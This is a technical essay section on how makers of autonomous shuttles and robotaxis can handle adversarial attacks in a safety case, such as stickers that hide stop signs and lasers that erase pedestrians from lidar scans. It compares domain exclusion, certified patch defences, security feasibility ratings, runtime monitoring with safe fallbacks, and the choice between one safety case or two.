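One reply is that insurers already price deliberate harms such as burglary, arson and car theft from past claims, even though burglars make choices and respond to locks and alarms. On this view, a vehicle maker should also be able to estimate how often people will alter road signs.

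The comparison is fair for much of the interference with robotaxis. Egg-throwing, slashed tyres and most fires damage one car at a time, and the operator usually finds out within minutes. With data from enough cities and years, individual offenders matter less, and the operator can predict its yearly losses reasonably well without knowing their motives.

Estimating risk from past claims works less well when many targets share one weakness. In the United States, thefts of some Hyundai and Kia cars rose sharply after videos on social media showed how to start them without a key. Past claims had given insurers little warning, because the weakness was already there and only public knowledge of it had changed. An altered sign that defeats a whole fleet's software poses the same kind of risk. Insurers commonly exclude war from ordinary policies because it is deliberate harm that can strike many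 customers at once.

Insurers also have an easier task than an approval authority. They can lose money one year and raise premiums the next, as long as income covers claims over time. The authority has to decide in advance whether the shuttle's risk to other road users is acceptable, and raising premiums later cannot undo a pedestrian's injuries.

Road authorities may have the most useful data, because they keep records of damaged signs. Suppose an inspection finds stickers or paint on one sign in 1,000. If the inspection found every altered sign, and the shuttle passes all signs equally often, q is at most 1 in 1,000 on the day of the inspection. This limit is based on observation, but it allows a total risk of about 1,000 in a million, more than 300 times the limit from the shuttle's tests. To argue for a lower limit, the maker has to show that most of those alterations are harmless to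 its detector, or judge how many people would want to design a harmful one.

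## Four ways to include attacks in a safety case

The maker of the hospital shuttle cannot work out the rate of future attacks from its test results, but it still has to write a safety case. It has four main options, which it can combine: exclude attacks from the operational design domain (ODD), prove that attacks within a stated limit will fail, cover attacks in a separate security case, or argue that the shuttle will detect an attack and respond safely. Two attacks on a shuttle travelling at 20 mph show how the options differ. In one, a printed sticker stops the camera's software from recognising a stop sign. In the other, a roadside laser removes a pedestrian from the lidar's scans.

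### Excluding attacks from the domain

A safety case can exclude attacks with a very short argument. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes a safety argument for a camera system that detects the railway track ahead of a train. The developers aimed to show that the system could cope with sensor noise, dust on the lens, bad weather and partly hidden track. They left out adversarial attacks because their risk analysis had rated the likelihood of one as "negligibly small", and they added that even academics question the benefit of hardening models against them. The only evidence they required for the exclusion was a written argument approved by a team with expertise in safety, AI and railways.

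This may be reasonable for a railway, where the operator can fence off much of the track. But the shuttle's stop signs stand beside public pavements, and its maker has no figure for the likelihood of an attack.

If the maker instead writes "no altered signs" into the ODD, the shuttle has to check that condition as it drives. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines ODD monitoring as checking that the conditions the vehicle's sensors measure satisfy the written specification. This works for rain, light and speed, but to detect an altered sign the shuttle would have to rely on the camera that the sticker has misled.

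The effect on risk depends on how many attacks the shuttle notices. Let d be the share of misses that it prevents by recognising that it has left its domain and stopping safely. With q (the share of signs attacked) and a (the share of attacks that work) as before, the attacks add

q × a × (1 − d)

to the failure rate. If d is zero, the exclusion changes the wording of the safety case and leaves the risk to pedestrians where it was.

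Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, warn that safety guarantees lapse outside the ODD and that it is not simple to tell when a vehicle has left it. Their example is a sign detector developed for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it, though the detector may have had too few examples to learn it. The stickered stop sign is more like the rare European sign, because it stands on a permitted road in permitted weather but the model can't handle it. Classing it as outside the ODD would not help the shuttle recognise it.

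Exclusion is more workable for the laser, because the shuttle can partly measure whether its lidar is working. *Hi-ALPS* (2025), a robustness test of six lidar-based detectors, notes that weather affects the whole scene, with fog adding false points and heavy snow removing real ones. An attacker may remove points from only one object, so a sudden loss confined to a few degrees of the scan is suspicious, though a dark or wet surface that reflects little light can also cause one.

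### Proving that a sticker cannot change the answer

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output for a given input. The standard example for patches is *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), which is designed to work with any image classifier. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, still described PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single-label images.

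The method covers parts of the image with square masks. The maker chooses the largest patch to defend against, then lays out the masks in a grid so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide.

Suppose the sticker makes the classifier read the stop sign as a speed limit. The defence then works as follows:

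1. The software makes 36 copies of the image, covers a different part of each, and classifies them all. If every copy gets the same label, it returns that label.
2. If the labels differ, the software takes each copy that disagrees with the majority and applies every mask to it again, as a second mask.
3. If a copy keeps its label under every second mask, the software returns that label. Otherwise it discards the copy.
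4. If it has discarded every copy that disagreed, it returns the majority label.

The proof requires only that the classifier label the clean sign correctly under every possible pair of masks. Wherever an attacker puts a sticker on the sign, one of the 36 masks covers it completely. The copy with that mask gets the label "stop", so the copies can't all agree on a wrong label in step 1. In step 3, a copy with a wrong label can't keep it under every second mask, because one of those masks covers the sticker and restores "stop". If "stop" is in the minority, the copy whose first mask covers the sticker keeps that label under every second mask, so the software returns it before reaching step 4. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

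The maker certifies an image by taking a clean, correctly labelled picture and checking every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. It labelled 83.9% of unaltered images correctly, about one percentage point less than the same classifier without the defence.

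Traffic signs are much harder to certify. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 pictures of German signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the pictures. A mask big enough to cover the patch can also cover the digits on a speed-limit sign, and without them a 30, a 50 and an 80 look the same. One network misclassified about 3% of pictures when the mask was at the edge, but 50% to 59% when it was in one of the four central positions. None of the 651 speed-limit pictures were certified.

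The team then trained the classifiers on masked signs, so that they learned to use whatever remained visible. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% on one network and 60.0% on the other. It is probably higher for stop signs, which have a distinctive outline, than for speed limit signs. However, the better defended network labelled only 93.7% of clean signs correctly, compared with 99.2% for the normal network without a defence, so it made about eight times as many errors.

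For the shuttle's safety case, a certified accuracy of 60% would limit *a* to 40% for stickers within the size limit, on signs like those in the test. Without the proof, the maker had to assume that every attack might work. The improvement is real but modest compared with a target of a few failures in a million. An attacker may also be able to choose the sign, and will then pick one that the proof does not cover.

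### Newer certificates and what they guarantee

Since 2025, researchers have tried to certify more images and to offer other kinds of guarantee. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) presents HiCert, which guarantees that a harmful patch will trigger a warning, rather than that the label will be correct. A warning is easier to guarantee, so more images can be certified.

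Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) address a different weakness in *MRCert*. The usual certificate applies to clean test images with known labels, but on the road the shuttle has no label to check against, and the sticker may already be in the picture. The shuttle could instead check the masked copies against its own answer. Zhou and colleagues prove that this never works when a patch has changed the answer on a previously certified image, because the mask that covers the patch restores the correct label, which disagrees with the shuttle's answer. Their method uses up to four masks at once and can certify some images that already contain a patch. *PatchCURE* (2023), a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of these images.

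| Defence | Test images | Patch size | Guarantee | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 2% | Correct label | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser with masked training | German traffic signs | 2.4% | Correct label | 60.0% |
| HiCert | ImageNet | 2% | Warning | 73.6% |
| MRCert | ImageNet, already attacked | 0.5% | Correct label, confirmed in service | 35.1% |

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure for correct labels, 75.5% on ImageNet with a 2% patch, using only one round of masking. In the main tests, exactly six of the masks cover any possible patch. If the masked copies disagree, the software returns the label that appears exactly six times. The theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but they don't rule out an attacker who influences the other copies so that a wrong label gets exactly six votes. Until someone proves that the vote is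 safe, a maker should not present the 75.5% as a guarantee in a safety case.

The proofs also don't cover much of what happens on a road. In a picture cropped tightly around a stop sign 75 centimetres wide, a 2.4% patch is a square about 12 centimetres wide. McAfee's two-inch strip of tape would fit inside that square, but two printed bars that cover 19% of a sign would not. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy falls to 46.1% for a patch covering 8% of the picture and to 20.5% for one covering a quarter. Splitting the patch also lowers certified accuracy, which was 63.2% for one 2% patch and 45.8% for two 1% patches in a test on 500 images.

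PatchCleanser also requires another program to find the sign and crop the picture first, which a hiding attack may prevent. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes ObjectSeeker, which applies masking to object detectors and certifies some objects against patches that would hide them. ObjectSeeker raised certified robustness by 10 to 40 percentage points over earlier methods. Defending against a poster that makes a false sign appear requires a different guarantee, because there is no real sign to certify.

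PatchCleanser is also slow. In its most accurate setting, it took 672 milliseconds per image, during which the shuttle travels six metres. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of images. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the defence on only some frames, or on several processors at once. Each certificate also covers only one image, whereas a tracker such as Apollo's needs four detections in a row. If 60% of frames were certified, independently of each other, all four frames in a given run would be certified only 13% of the time. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the true figure is probably higher.

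For the lidar, the nearest equivalent is *PointCert* (2023), which classifies point clouds and guarantees the same label if an attacker adds, deletes or changes fewer than a certain number of points. A laser that erases nearly all of a pedestrian's points exceeds any such limit, since no classifier can guarantee detecting a person from a scan that contains no trace of them. A useful guarantee would have to start with the sensor and bound how many points a laser can displace.

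### Rating attacks in a separate security case

The maker could leave both attacks to its security engineers, who would write a security case, a structured argument that the risk from attackers is acceptable. Under ISO/SAE 21434, they rate how feasible each attack is. One method in the standard gives points for five things an attacker needs, with more points for a harder attack. A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. An assessor might score the two examples like this:

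| What the attacker needs | Designing a new sticker | Copying a published sticker | Building a laser device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | None: 0 | Several experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Custom-built: 7 |
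| Total | 24 | 2 | 39 |
| Feasibility | Low | High | Very low |

The engineers then combine this rating with the severity of the harm to get a risk value from 1 to 5, and decide which risks to treat.

The sticker's rating depends heavily on judgement. If the assessor thinks the design would take three weeks instead of six, the time score drops from 17 to 4 and the total to 11, which raises the feasibility from low to high. Publication has an even larger effect. Even the laser's total, which looks more secure, could fall to about 12 if someone sold a finished device that a competent buyer could use within a week. A security case that accepts the risk of an attack because the attack is difficult therefore needs a rule for when to reassess it, for example whenever someone publishes a working method.

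These ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank attacks without measuring how far apart they are. The maker can't add "low" to a failure rate of 3 in a million. It also can't convert "low" into a frequency, because the method measures what an attack requires of the attacker, not how many people want to carry it out. Dropping a stone from a bridge onto a car would get the highest feasibility rating because anyone can do it, yet it is rare.

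Safety engineers use ordinal ratings too. Under ISO 26262, they assign each hazard a class for severity, exposure and controllability, and these classes determine how rigorous the development must be. But the exposure classes correspond roughly to shares of driving time, whereas feasibility classes are not tied to how often attacks happen.

Feasibility ratings can still contribute to a safety argument without being treated as probabilities. For example, the maker could require an independent team to test every attack that is rated high or medium and could kill someone. The team would get a stated budget, such as three months and full access to the software, and the safety case would report how often the team's best attack worked. That measured rate is a lower limit on a for an attacker with the same budget, in units that the rest of the safety case can use. The maker would still have to judge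 q.

### Detecting an attack and responding safely

A maker that can't prevent every attack can try to limit the harm. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* divides the software that watches a model in service into three types: monitors that check conditions against the written ODD, those that look for inputs unlike the training data, and those that look for signs that the model is about to make a mistake.

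An ODD monitor would accept the stickered sign. A monitor for unusual inputs might flag the sticker, but it might also flag harmless graffiti, since models can handle some unusual inputs and fail on ordinary ones. Some monitors of the third type look for labels that flip or objects that vanish between frames. If the sticker makes the model miss the sign from the start of the approach, these monitors have no disappearance to detect.

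An attacker who knows about a monitor can search for a pattern that both fools the detector and keeps the monitor's alarm score low. This is harder than fooling the detector alone, and may sometimes be impossible, but a detection rate measured on old stickers is weak evidence of how often the monitor would catch such an attack. The safety case should use a value of d from tests in which the attackers knew about the monitor and tried to evade it.

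The shuttle has a simpler defence because it drives a fixed route. If its map shows a stop sign at a junction, it can stop there whether or not the camera detects one. A sticker can't change the map. If the authority has removed the sign, the shuttle loses a few seconds by stopping. This protects against the hidden stop sign better than any published patch certificate, but it doesn't help with new or temporary signs.

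A robotaxi fleet can use its maps in a similar way. If the operator responds to three missed detections of a mapped sign by telling every car to stop there anyway, only the first three of the 150 approaches in the earlier example rely on the camera. The operator can then ask the road authority to clean the sign.

Maps can also help reveal the laser attack. The pedestrian isn't on the map, but the wall behind them may be, and a laser that erases everything in one direction also erases the wall. The shuttle can then detect that part of the scan is wrong, but not what it should contain.

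A vehicle's response to a problem matters as much as detecting it. An automated vehicle that can't continue normally carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which brings it to the safest state it can reach, usually a stop. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the vehicle stopped affected safety after a fault. The 2026 paper concludes that a vehicle with a fault shouldn't be treated as simply working or not working.

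For the shuttle, slowing down may be enough. Suppose its camera and radar can reliably detect a pedestrian up to ten metres away, it takes half a second to react, and it brakes comfortably at 3.4 m/s². The highest speed v at which it can stop in time satisfies

0.5v + v²/(2 × 3.4) = 10

which gives 6.7 metres per second, or 15 mph. The shuttle could therefore continue at 15 mph without relying on the lidar, as long as the ten-metre figure holds in the current light and weather and the attacker isn't misleading the camera too.

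A fallback can also cause new accidents. Chen and colleagues compared safety measures for OpenPilot in simulation, including a machine-learning controller that took over when it disagreed strongly with the main software. In the attacks that falsified the distance to the car ahead, the controller cut forward collisions from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%. But the share of runs in which the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it rose from 17.5% to 65.8%, even though the researchers had given the controller correct sensor data. A maker has to test the fallback's own driving and count every type of accident it causes.

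### Attackers who want the vehicle to stop

Xiang and colleagues object to defences that only give a warning because an attacker can trigger the warning every time. If the shuttle stops at each warning, an attacker can stop it whenever they want, and there is no driver to take over. HiCert's higher certified accuracy is therefore worth less to a driverless shuttle than to a car with an attentive driver.

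Anyone can already halt a robotaxi by standing in front of it or placing a traffic cone, so a sticker that makes a shuttle pause at 20 mph adds little risk. An attack that stops vehicles is more serious if the attacker can act from a distance, on a fast road, or against many vehicles at once. The maker can reduce the harm by letting vehicles slow down before they stop and by choosing stopping places that don't block a junction or a hospital entrance. The operator can also require a person to confirm the problem before more than a few vehicles in one area stop. Waiting for confirmation is risky if the attack is real, so the vehicles should drive slowly in the meantime.

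The maker also has to keep the argument up to date. Hodge and colleagues write that a deployed system should keep checking its safety requirements and log any violation that would invalidate the safety case. They also call for an update strategy that covers how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its impact, and fix the problem. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, calls such measurements safety performance indicators. For the stop sign, a good indicator would be the number of mapped signs the camera missed. The shuttle can log these misses even when nobody knows the cause.

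An update can weaken one defence while it improves another. *ATLAS* found that lidar detectors with better scores on clean data tended to recover better from erased points but were often easier to fool with injected ones. A more accurate detector could therefore make the shuttle better at finding a partly hidden pedestrian but more likely to brake for a false wall. The maker's old attack tests would no longer apply, even though ordinary test results had improved.

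### One safety case or two

All four options leave open whether the argument about attackers belongs in the safety case itself. *Security-Informed Safety: If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) argues that it does. The paper examines what happens to structured safety cases when someone may be trying to cause a failure. The claim that the shuttle stops at stop signs rests on a million clean encounters, and a sticker that hides the sign undermines that claim, regardless of which document mentions the sticker. The British code of practice PAS 11281 (2018) takes the same approach to connected vehicles and deals specifically with the effect of security on safety.

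Johnson and Kelly (2019), at the University of York, argued in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* that safety and security should remain separate processes. In their view, methods that unify the two ignore real differences in process, language and philosophy, which is why none had been widely adopted. They proposed that each team keep its own methods and experts and exchange specific information with the other at agreed points.

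Keeping the safety and security cases separate also has practical advantages. Many people need to read a safety case, including regulators and sometimes the public, but a security case may list working attacks that should not be shared as widely. The security case can also go out of date sooner, because new research can change an attack's feasibility rating at any time, while a braking test stays valid until the vehicle or its conditions change.

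Standards and regulators mostly treat safety and security separately. UL 4600 requires a single safety case that takes security into account but leaves the detailed security methods to other standards. The UN has separate regulations for cyber security and automated driving, while EASA's aviation guidance comes closer to merging safety and security. Hodge and colleagues list cyber-attacks, faults and changing user needs among the reasons an autonomous system's behaviour may change during its life. On that view, a safety case that covers the system's whole life has to address cyber-attacks.

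Separate security and perception teams can handle altered signs and spoofed sensors if they share one specific claim. The security engineers would state what an attacker could plausibly do to a stop sign, including the size of the sticker and the effort involved. The perception engineers would test or certify the detector against such stickers and report how often the stickers fooled it. The safety case would include that result, the response when the detector fails, and the events that would invalidate the result, such as the publication of a stronger attack.

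Without a shared claim, each team can leave the altered sign to the other, and each document still looks complete on its own. An approval authority can check for this gap by asking both teams to identify the test that covers a stop sign with stickers on it.
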